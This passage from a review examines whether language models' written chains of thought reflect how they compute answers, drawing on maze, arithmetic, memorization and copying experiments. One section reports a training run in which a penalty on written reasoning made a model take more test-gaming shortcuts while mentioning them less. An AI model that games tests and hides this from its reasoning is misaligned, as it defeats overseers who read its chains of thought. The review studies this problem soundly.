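Training for reasoning reduced these effects in a later model but did not remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, which had learned to use chains of thought through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare shifts was smaller than in earlier models and appeared mainly on harder examples.

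### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A model may produce even a single step such as 4 × 6 = 24 without recalling the fact or following a general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four open models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without a chain of thought, using activation patching to find the components that affect the answer. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons (single units in the part of a layer that processes each position separately) in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

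The model subtracts by combining the effects of many neurons. One responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and for "226 − 68 =" the correct answer, 158, gets the highest total. Similarly, a neuron for results from 20 to 29 and another for multiples of 6 would together single out 24 as the answer to 4 × 6. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

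To test whether the patterns mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It stayed above zero partly because several other patterns still supported the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support.

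The mechanism handles many combinations of numbers without storing each one, but it doesn't guarantee the right result. Nikankin and colleagues place it between memorization and a robust algorithm. They studied models that treat a number up to about 1,000 as one token, and acknowledge that models that use a separate token for each digit might work differently.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same approach to changes of surface form. In three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found a core of neurons that contributed to the same calculation in symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This supports a common mechanism,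 but it is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the researchers copied activations from late layers, where a probe can already read the answer. The copying may therefore have supplied the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

These findings concern how a model gets 24 from 4 and 6, not whether it then uses the 24 to get 19. A model could get each number from partial rules and still combine the steps correctly, just as a pupil can reason with a memorized multiplication table.

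### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

Some recent outputs of language models are far harder to explain by copying. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n increases. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the proof constructs sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean that assumes only two earlier results.

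Erdős had used a square grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi with whole-number a and b. The model replaced these with a sequence of ever larger number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified and simplified the proof, and in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* they trace several of its main ideas to earlier work in number theory. The new idea was to let the size of the number system grow without limit.

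The model must have drawn on its training for the earlier ideas, but it had no known disproof to copy, and most experts believed the conjecture. Such claims have to be checked against the literature. In 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions, as Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* recounts. In the unit distance case, specialists found the pieces in the literature but not the argument that joined them. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that a suitable group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one. Her view concerns how difficult the idea was and doesn't show whether the model copied it. A system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also arrived at the central construction with internet access disabled, according to *Stellar Colosseum*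 (2026).

Verbatim copying therefore cannot explain the proof, and a fixed template probably doesn't either, because the argument adapts ideas from one field to a problem in another. But the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, so checking the proof can't show whether the chain of thought describes the computation. The model very probably needed its chain, which ran to hundreds of pages according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. However, the rows of dots showed that a model can need a text that describes its reasoning poorly.

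OpenAI published only an abridged and rewritten version of the chain. Arul Shankar, another of the mathematicians, observed that most of it was spent trying to find a counterexample and that the model became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. This is evidence about the model's search only if the edited version accurately represents the original chain and the original chain reflects the computation. Timothy Gowers, who also contributed to the remarks, suggested that much more "actual thought" may lie behind each step the model displays. Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original output, so the mathematicians could not test whether the chain reflects the computation by cutting or altering it.

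## Why fine-tuning on chains of thought cannot confirm that a model reasons

Outside experts could not test the chain behind the unit distance proof, but researchers who train their own models can choose every trace and check every step that the model then writes. Suppose they fine-tune a model on thousands of worked solutions like the one for Ana's pencils. Given new problems of the same kind, the model now writes correct steps and correct answers. It seems natural to conclude that it has learned to work out its answers by those steps. The argument against this conclusion has three premises:

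1. The fine-tuning loss rewards a model only for matching the tokens of the traces and answers.
2. Different internal processes can match those tokens equally well.
3. Test problems that resemble the training problems do not distinguish between those processes.

If the premises are true, good traces and high scores after fine-tuning neither show that a model reasons nor show that it doesn't. A model fine-tuned on pencil problems may well multiply 4 by 6 and subtract 5, but we need other evidence to confirm that it does.

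### What it takes to match the tokens

The loss formula rewards only matching tokens, but a model may have to calculate a token to predict it. A model can memorize the solutions to ten training problems, but a small model cannot store the solutions to millions of problems in which the numbers and the relations between them vary. A general procedure may then be the easiest way to lower the loss.

A loss that scores only tokens can still produce reasoning, much as pupils can learn arithmetic from a teacher who marks only their answers. But the loss is the same for a model that reasons and one that reaches the same probabilities in another way, so it cannot show which of the two fine-tuning has produced.

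### Solving mazes with traces from other mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether traces have to make sense for a model to benefit from training on them. Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to check, so they used the steps of the search algorithm A*, each of which is either right or wrong. The task was to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell in a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The model read a description of the maze, then wrote a trace and a plan, which is a list of moves. A plan counted as correct if it moved only between adjacent free cells and ended at the goal, even if a shorter path existed.

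A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest score from the open list to the closed list and adds its free neighbors to the open list, until it reaches the goal. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5). The cell (1, 4) is one step from the start, and one column and one row from the goal, so its score is 1 + 2 = 3. The cell (0, 3) scores 1 + 4 = 5. A* therefore explores (1, 4) first, and the trace records "close 1 4 c1 c2", which gives the cell's coordinates followed by g and h.

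The researchers used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, but cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained the models from random starting values, so the models had learned only from mazes. One training set had 500,000 mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which produces corridors without loops. Another had 500,000 mazes with randomly scattered walls. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 mazes of each of five types, including Drunkard mazes, which are caves dug by a random walk.

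A program replayed every trace, updating the open and closed lists, and rejected any trace that contained an illegal step or led to a different path from the one in the plan. After training on correct traces, the Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. That share is high, given that traces can run to thousands of tokens and a single mistake made a trace invalid, though Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize the correct plans that followed invalid traces. The share was lower, at 81.1%, for the model trained and tested on random-wall mazes.

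The researchers then trained new models on swapped traces, giving each maze the trace of a different maze. The traces still had the right format and each maze still came with its own correct path, but the trace now contained no information about the maze in question. The table shows the percentage of mazes that each model solved:

| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops) | Drunkard | Random walls |
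|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than training on correct traces did, although the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one. The gap was largest on Drunkard mazes, where the random-wall models scored 62.1% with correct traces and 95.4% with swapped ones. When the researchers repeated the training from different starting values, the gap narrowed, with scores of 66.3% and 87.8%.

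A model trained on swapped traces cannot find the path by following the search in its trace. It must use another method, perhaps computing at the extra token positions, as other models did with rows of dots. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model used the steps it wrote. The result is weaker evidence about the model trained on correct traces, which could still take its path from the trace. Even so, in 8.2% of that model's responses across the five test sets, the trace followed the rules of A* but the plan took a different path.

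The swapped models may have done better partly because tracking a real search gives a model more opportunities to go wrong before it reaches the answer. After training on correct random-wall traces, 31.1% of responses contained text that the checking program could not parse, compared with 4.5% after training on swapped traces. Some models also kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a plan.

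Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all were swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded the result for correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The drop also shows that the model was sensitive to what the traces contained, since swapping a quarter of them would otherwise not have lowered accuracy.

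Finally, they trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans. The random-wall model with correct traces improved its accuracy on its own type of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the Wilson model with correct traces, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and the share of valid traces stayed at about 98%. The Wilson model with swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy and still wrote no valid traces. So rewarding correct plans can weaken the connection between trace and plan, but it doesn't always.

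### False steps before correct answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), from the same group at Arizona State University, made a similar comparison with pretrained models and questions in English. Their traces have two steps, one that names the type of question and one that quotes the relevant fact from a passage. One question asks where else a man worked while he was employed by Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace identifies the relation "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant job, but the training answer is still the museum.

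They fine-tuned two small models on answers alone, on correct traces and on incorrect traces, always with correct answers. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model then answered correctly:

| Questions | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
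| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The best training method depended on the questions. In most rows, neither correct nor incorrect traces improved much on training with answers alone, so we can learn little from these tasks about what makes a trace useful. The exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct traces added 22.9 points and incorrect ones added 16.9, so most of the benefit did not depend on the traces being correct.

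Bhambri and colleagues conclude that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent, because a statistical test found no significant association between them. But a nonsignificant result does not show that there is no association. They also ran the test only on models trained with incorrect traces, where an association would be surprising.

The traces that work best for training a model also differ from those that people find most helpful. On the CoTemp questions, most of the models tested answered best after training on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. But 100 people who rated examples gave these traces a score of 3.31 out of 5 for helping them understand the model's conclusion, compared with 4.86 for the correct two-step traces.

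### Two procedures that fit the same training data

The maze models are not quite evidence that different processes can match the training tokens equally well. Their answers were about equally accurate, but a model given one maze cannot predict the trace of another, so the losses on the traces must have differed. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer case in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, where they trained models from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end.

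If a model replaces the letters first, ABCD becomes NOPQ and then OPQN. If it first moves the first letter to the end, ABCD becomes BCDA and then OPQN. The order changes the intermediate string but not the answer. Models trained on one order and then asked for the other always wrote the wrong intermediate string and the right answer, apparently because they kept to the order they had learned. During training, the rule "apply the operations in the order given" and the rule "always use this order" would have produced the same tokens and so the same loss.

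The opposite mismatch also occurred. The researchers trained models on three of the four pairs of operations, then tested them on the fourth, which was to move the first letter twice. The models wrote the intermediate string correctly in every case but gave the right answer in only 0.01%. In training, whenever the first step moved a letter, the second had replaced the letters. Zhao, Tan and colleagues attribute such failures to the models using the most similar combination in the training data.

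### Tests that resemble the training problems

When those models received new strings with familiar pairs of operations, they wrote the entire chain and the answer correctly 100% of the time. A researcher who ran only this test would have missed that the models could not combine the operations freely.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues found similar failures when they changed the length or format of the problems. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on a single number of operations failed with other numbers. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question also reduced accuracy, especially when the change affected the letters or the names of the operations. The researchers relate all this to a bound on the loss:

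test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss, Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems as a group, and n is the number of training problems. The bound is meant to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. If the test problems come from the same source as the training problems, Δ is zero. If there are also many training problems, the last term is small, and the test loss can exceed the training loss only slightly. The formula has no term for how the model works, which fits the premise that similar tests do not distinguish between different processes.

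The bound, however, holds only for a model that is fixed before the training problems are drawn, or with an extra term for how much a model can memorize. Otherwise, a lookup table that stored every training problem would have a training loss of zero but fail on every new problem, even one from the same source. This also limits the premise, because a test with new problems of a familiar type can rule out the recall of whole solutions, though not a rule that is too narrow, such as always using the same order. The bound also does not predict failure on unfamiliar problems, because it only sets an upper limit on the loss.

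Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in this range, 35.0% of those with traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those with traces of 4,000 to 4,500. The A* algorithm works the same way at any length. Some decline is still expected, because a longer trace offers more chances for a slip. But if slips at a constant rate were the only cause, a model that solved 67.8% of mazes at around 2,250 tokens would solve about 48% at 4,250, rather than 16.2%.

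The length of the traces could also mislead an observer who looked only at familiar problems. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model wrote longer traces for problems that required more search, as if it were adjusting its effort to the difficulty. The rank correlation between the length of its traces and that of the true A* traces was 0.98 on these mazes, but only 0.02 on random-wall mazes. The model also solved only five of 100 trivial problems with nothing between the start and the goal.

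These results show how narrow a model's competence can be, but not that it has only memorized strings. When Zhao, Tan and colleagues added a few examples of an unseen combination to the training data, about 0.015% of the total, the models learned to handle that combination in general. They interpret this as evidence that performance depends on similarity to the training data. But a model that only stored strings would need an example of each one. Learning from so few examples suggests that the models had already learned the separate operations and could reuse them.

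### Larger pretrained models and correct traces

The maze and letter models started from random values, so they had no prior knowledge that a trace could draw on or contradict. Pretrained models already associate words with one another and may already be able to solve the task. There is more evidence that correct traces matter for these models.

*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025) describes a method called ReGiFT. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write traces for reading comprehension questions, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the traces. They then tested it on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal whether a model relies on stereotypes. On questions about religion, the model scored 87.3% after training on traces that ended in correct answers, 72.4% after training on all traces, and 13.4% after training on traces that ended in wrong answers.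 On questions about nationality, the model trained on traces with wrong answers scored 14.4%, compared with 42.1% for the original Llama model.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the reasoning is correct. However, they classified traces by their final answers, and they acknowledge that a trace with a correct answer may still contain bad reasoning. Training on the wrong traces therefore also taught the model wrong answers, which alone could explain the collapse. In the maze and question-answering experiments, by contrast, every training answer was correct.

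Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone gave 65.8% on the religion questions, while the full set of traces with correct answers gave 90.3%, so the traces clearly helped. But the researchers would also have needed to train on swapped traces to learn whether the model benefited from the original traces' reasoning or merely from writing at length before answering. Training on a fifth of the traces gave nearly the same result, 90.5%, which may mean that the training mostly drew out an ability Llama already had.

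Valmeekam and colleagues did make that comparison with a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, this time with the A* steps written out in English:

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

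Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with their main experiment, since training on swapped traces, which came from other mazes, raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training without any traces raised it to 99.7%. Correct traces did better than swapped ones on all five types of maze, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four. The surprising finding from the small models, that another maze's trace helps as much as the right one, therefore did not carry over to Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have been trained on mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format.

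Results on the CoTemp questions also varied with model size. The two small models had done best with incorrect traces, but when Bhambri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 82.9% without traces, 82.0% with correct ones and 79.3% with incorrect ones. The differences are small, but correct traces led to higher accuracy than incorrect ones, as they did with Qwen3-8B. Larger pretrained models probably depend more on a trace's content, or lose more accuracy when it conflicts with what they have learned.

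The maze models show that a model can get high scores without using the meaning of its trace, and that a researcher cannot detect this from the scores alone. They do not show that large pretrained models ignore the content of their training traces. Zhao, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B and found trends similar to those in their small models, but they again used artificial strings.

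The description of chain-of-thought reasoning as a "brittle mirage" outside the training data also fits poorly with the strongest current models. One of them disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem with no known solution to imitate. This is compatible with the argument about fine-tuning, which concerns only tests that resemble the training problems.

### Planning that the traces did not contain

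Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that training on traces can produce more than imitation, in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic school math problems and their solutions. Each problem defines a network of quantities, and the solution calculates only those needed to answer the question. For example, if a problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2 and asks for Y, the solution calculates X and Y but not E. The real problems are much longer, and their sentences are in random order.

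Ye and colleagues designed their problems so that the model could not recall whole solutions. Their harder set has at least 90 trillion solution templates (the patterns left after removing numbers and names), and no template appeared in both training and testing. The model solved 99% of new problems of the same length as those in training. Problems in the harder training set needed at most 21 operations, but the model still solved most problems that needed 28 to 32. It almost never calculated a quantity that the question did not require.

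To write only the necessary steps, the model has to establish which quantities matter before it starts. The researchers used probes to look for this information in the model's activations. At the end of the question, before the solution began, a probe could identify with 99.6% accuracy whether a quantity was necessary, on harder problems no longer than those in training. On problems with 32 operations, its accuracy was 95.5%. The same method worked much less well on a model with random parameters, so the probes were not just learning the task themselves.

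The probes' errors also coincided with the model's. When the researchers changed which quantity a problem asked for, the model sometimes calculated an unnecessary one. The probe was right about 90% of the time across all quantities in the harder problems of this kind, but only 17 to 24% of the time for the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to calculate. This means the model's activations had usually represented these quantities as necessary before it wrote anything. Probes could also predict some wrong answers in which the model tried to calculate a quantity before it had the numbers it needed.

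This refutes the claim that a model trained on traces can learn only their wording, but not the argument that good traces and scores are insufficient evidence. Ye and colleagues provided the kind of additional evidence that argument requires by controlling all the training data, excluding shared templates, testing longer problems and examining the activations. Without these precautions, 99% accuracy on familiar problems could have come from a narrower process. The matching errors make it likely that the model uses the information the probes found, but only changing the activations could confirm this.

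A solution lists the necessary quantities in a workable order, but no step explains how to identify them. The model learned this planning although no training text described it. It even learned the dependencies among quantities that were irrelevant to the question, though it did not need them to match the training solutions. Training it to match the tokens therefore only partly determined its internal process, and its correct solutions do not show the stage at which it decided what to calculate.

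Ye and colleagues caution against applying these findings directly to models such as GPT-4. A small model trained on only one kind of problem is likely to learn a method for solving it, whereas a large model may rely on many other patterns from its training.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Outside researchers cannot run such experiments on the largest commercial models, but developers sometimes publish relevant observations. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

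Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

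The penalty in this run discouraged certain text, whereas supervised fine-tuning on good traces encourages certain text. But both methods score the text, and such training can change what a model writes without a corresponding change in its behavior. Anyone who judged this model by its chains of thought would have concluded it was taking fewer shortcuts when it was probably taking more. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

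Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the chains were hidden, presumably from the system that applied the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

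## How copying can lead a model to wrong answers

A model that imitates its training traces without reasoning can still answer correctly, so copying is not necessarily harmful. It damages reasoning only if it sometimes leads a model to a wrong answer when the model had what it needed for the right one. Recall from training could do this if a common phrase displaced the token that the problem requires. Copying in context could do it if the model repeated a number already on the page instead of calculating a new one. The evidence about copying in context is stronger, because researchers can change the text in a model's context much more easily than its training data.

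### Comparing a model's choices with its training data

Studying recall requires knowing what a model was trained on, which developers rarely publish. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used OLMo 2, an open model with a searchable training corpus. Their method, STIM, gives each token in a chain of thought three scores for how closely the probabilities the model assigns follow frequencies in that corpus.

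The local score concerns the text immediately before the token. STIM finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus together with the token. It then takes the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities at that point, counts how often each of them follows the same words in the corpus, and compares the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

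Here n is the number of candidates and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate i (the formula assumes no ties). The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For example, suppose there are five candidates instead of 20, and the two most probable tokens swap places in the frequency ranking while the other three keep theirs. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

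The long-range score measures how often each candidate occurs in the corpus alongside the five question tokens that most influenced the prediction. The mid-range score does the same with five influential tokens from the chain written so far. The source with the highest score is considered dominant.

In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often "pitanga" occurred in a list of two fruits. It went through the list and wrongly concluded that it had found pitanga "appearing 5 times". The 5 had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. Li and colleagues infer that the model wrote 5 because "appearing 5" is a frequent phrase, not because it had counted. In another example, the model converted the binary number 10010110 to 180 instead of 150. The local score was −0.19 and the mid-range score was 0.09, and the strongest association was with numbers and symbols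 in the question.

A single wrong token can lead a whole chain to the wrong answer. In one GSM8K problem, Rick killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night, and three times as many wolves as cougars. The correct solution is 15 − 3 = 12 cougars and 3 × 12 = 36 wolves, which makes 48 animals today and 73 in total. The model correctly added 10 and 15, but then wrote 3 × 3 = 9 wolves. It then got 12 cougars, 9 + 12 = 21 animals today and 25 + 21 = 46 in total. The only mistake is the second 3 in "3 × 3", which should have been 12.

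Li and colleagues use this example to show how an error spreads. They give no scores for it, so the example does not show where the 3 came from. The model followed the question in dealing with the wolves before the cougars, so it needed the 12 before it had calculated it. The question also contains the word "three" twice. The wrong 3 could therefore come from the question, from a recalled phrase such as "3 × 3 = 9", or from both.

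### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Li and colleagues tested the version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, on the bare formulas from GSM8K solutions, on counting fruit and on capitalizing book titles. They also made a less familiar version of each task. They used large, decimal or binary numbers in the problems, chose rarer fruits or longer lists, and asked the model to capitalize only the last word of a title. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. The table compares accuracy with and without a chain of thought on the other tasks:

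| Task | Familiar, no chain | Familiar, chain | Unfamiliar, no chain | Unfamiliar, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 33.3 | 89.8 | 11.3 | 39.3 |
| Counting | 40.5 | 43.1 | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| Capitalization | 87.5 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 53.1 |

Writing out steps reduced accuracy on ordinary book titles from 87.5% to 26.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model could retrieve well-known titles directly, whereas going through a title word by word gave it more chances to write a spurious continuation. A small error rate per word would be enough to cause this drop. If a title counts as correct only when every word is right, a model that gets each word right 83% of the time will get about 27% of seven-word titles right. The direct answers probably relied on recall, so recall helped there, and the failure came from the word-by-word procedure.

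To find out which source was associated with errors, the researchers sampled 200 wrong answers per task and version. A separate model identified the first faulty step in each chain, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in it. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. The share was between 44% and 66% in the other tasks and versions, and no higher than 57% in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

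This does not mean that memorized phrases caused 67% of the errors, because one of the three scores has to be the highest even if all of them are low. A better test is whether tokens with high scores are more likely to be wrong, and to some extent they are. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was one of the wrong ones 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token. On GSM8K problems, the figures were 46% and 16%.

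Incorrect steps had higher scores than correct ones on unfamiliar problems, but lower scores on familiar ones. Li and colleagues conclude that whether memorized patterns help or mislead depends on whether they fit the problem. The differences can be small, though. In the 7-billion-parameter model, correct answers averaged 0.39 and wrong ones 0.36 on familiar problems, compared with 0.44 and 0.47 on unfamiliar ones.

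The larger difficulty is that STIM measures a correlation, which can suggest where recall may have misled a model but does not prove that it did. Training teaches a model to predict text, so its preferences should resemble frequencies in the text even where it calculates. After "4 × 6 =", the most frequent number is probably also the correct one, so a model that multiplied would score as high as one that recalled the answer. Something else could also affect both the model's preferences and the frequencies. Small numbers are frequent in most texts, and a model that has lost count may favor them after any phrase. To show that the phrase "appearing 5" caused the error, someone would have to train a similar model on data without it and check whether the error disappears.

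### A wrong number at the end of a correct chain

Copying in context is easier to test, because the researcher can choose what text the model has available to copy. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) edited the chains of thought from GSM8K problems that three small instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B) had solved correctly. Liu then placed each edited chain at the start of the model's response, followed by the marker that introduces the final answer, so the model had to answer immediately.

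The table shows the edits applied to the pencil problem and the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model still answered correctly. The set of problems varies slightly between rows.

| Chain | Pencil version | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Wrong steps, correct answer | 5 × 7 = 31. 31 − 6 = 19. | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
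| Wrong steps, wrong answer | 5 × 7 = 31. 31 − 6 = 14. | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 14. | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Cut before the answer | 4 × 6 = 24. | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Cut, with a neutral last sentence | 4 × 6 = 24. The answer is determined by the steps above. | 46.1 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| No chain | | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Gemma handled the injected format poorly and scored only 60.4% even with a correct chain, so its other scores are harder to interpret. For Qwen and Llama, wrong steps did not lower scores as long as the chain ended with the correct answer. When correct steps were followed by a wrong answer, the steps did almost nothing to prevent errors, and Qwen repeated the wrong number 92.4% of the time.

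Qwen might have failed these problems even without a wrong number to copy. With 1.5 billion parameters, it might be unable to get from "4 × 6 = 24" to 19 without writing the next step. Liu's shortened chains, which were cut before the answer, test this possibility. They gave Qwen less information than the chains with the wrong last number, yet its accuracy rose from 7.6% to 39.9%. It was relying on the remaining steps, because it got only 10.6% right without any chain. So in roughly a third of these problems, Qwen could use those steps to finish the calculation, but gave a wrong answer when there was a wrong number to copy. This is the best evidence that copying can override a computation that a model is able to do.

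When a neutral closing sentence restored a proper ending without supplying a number, the accuracy of Qwen and Llama stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is evidence against the explanation that cutting the chain helped simply by changing its format.

Removing the wrong number raised accuracy by 32 percentage points in Qwen, but only 10 in Llama and 5 in Gemma. In 237 of Qwen's 308 shortened chains, a single operation on numbers in the last remaining sentence was enough to reach the answer. Qwen got 45.1% of these right, and 22.5% of the others. It still failed on most problems after the wrong number was removed. Some of those failures may also come from copying, since a shortened chain can still end in a number such as 24. Liu does not claim to know whether copying suppresses the calculation or just takes its place.

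Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a similar result with a model twice the size. Qwen2.5-3B answered 58% of a set of GSM8K problems correctly when given chains without an answer line, and 6% when given only the question. When Garcia ended the same steps with an emphatic wrong answer, the model gave that wrong answer 87% of the time.

Liu also looked for the attention heads responsible. In Llama, disabling the five heads that attended most to the answer in the chain lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while disabling five random heads had no effect. The top five heads overlapped with the model's induction heads more than chance would predict. In Qwen, disabling the top five had no effect, and Liu had to disable 17 heads to roughly halve accuracy, so small models do not all share a single copying component.

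### Reading the answer and writing the chain

These experiments test only the answer readout, so we can't tell from them how a model arrives at the numbers when it writes the chain itself.

When Liu let the three models solve 500 problems freely, the final answer matched the last number in the chain 96 to 97% of the time overall, and 90.5 to 95.7% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu takes this as a sign that the shortcut also operates in normal use, arguing that errors would otherwise be spread over other numbers in the chain. But we would expect the same match from a model that calculates while it writes, makes a mistake, and then reports its result. The more useful finding is that when the last number in the chain was not the correct answer, the models answered correctly in at most 3% of cases.

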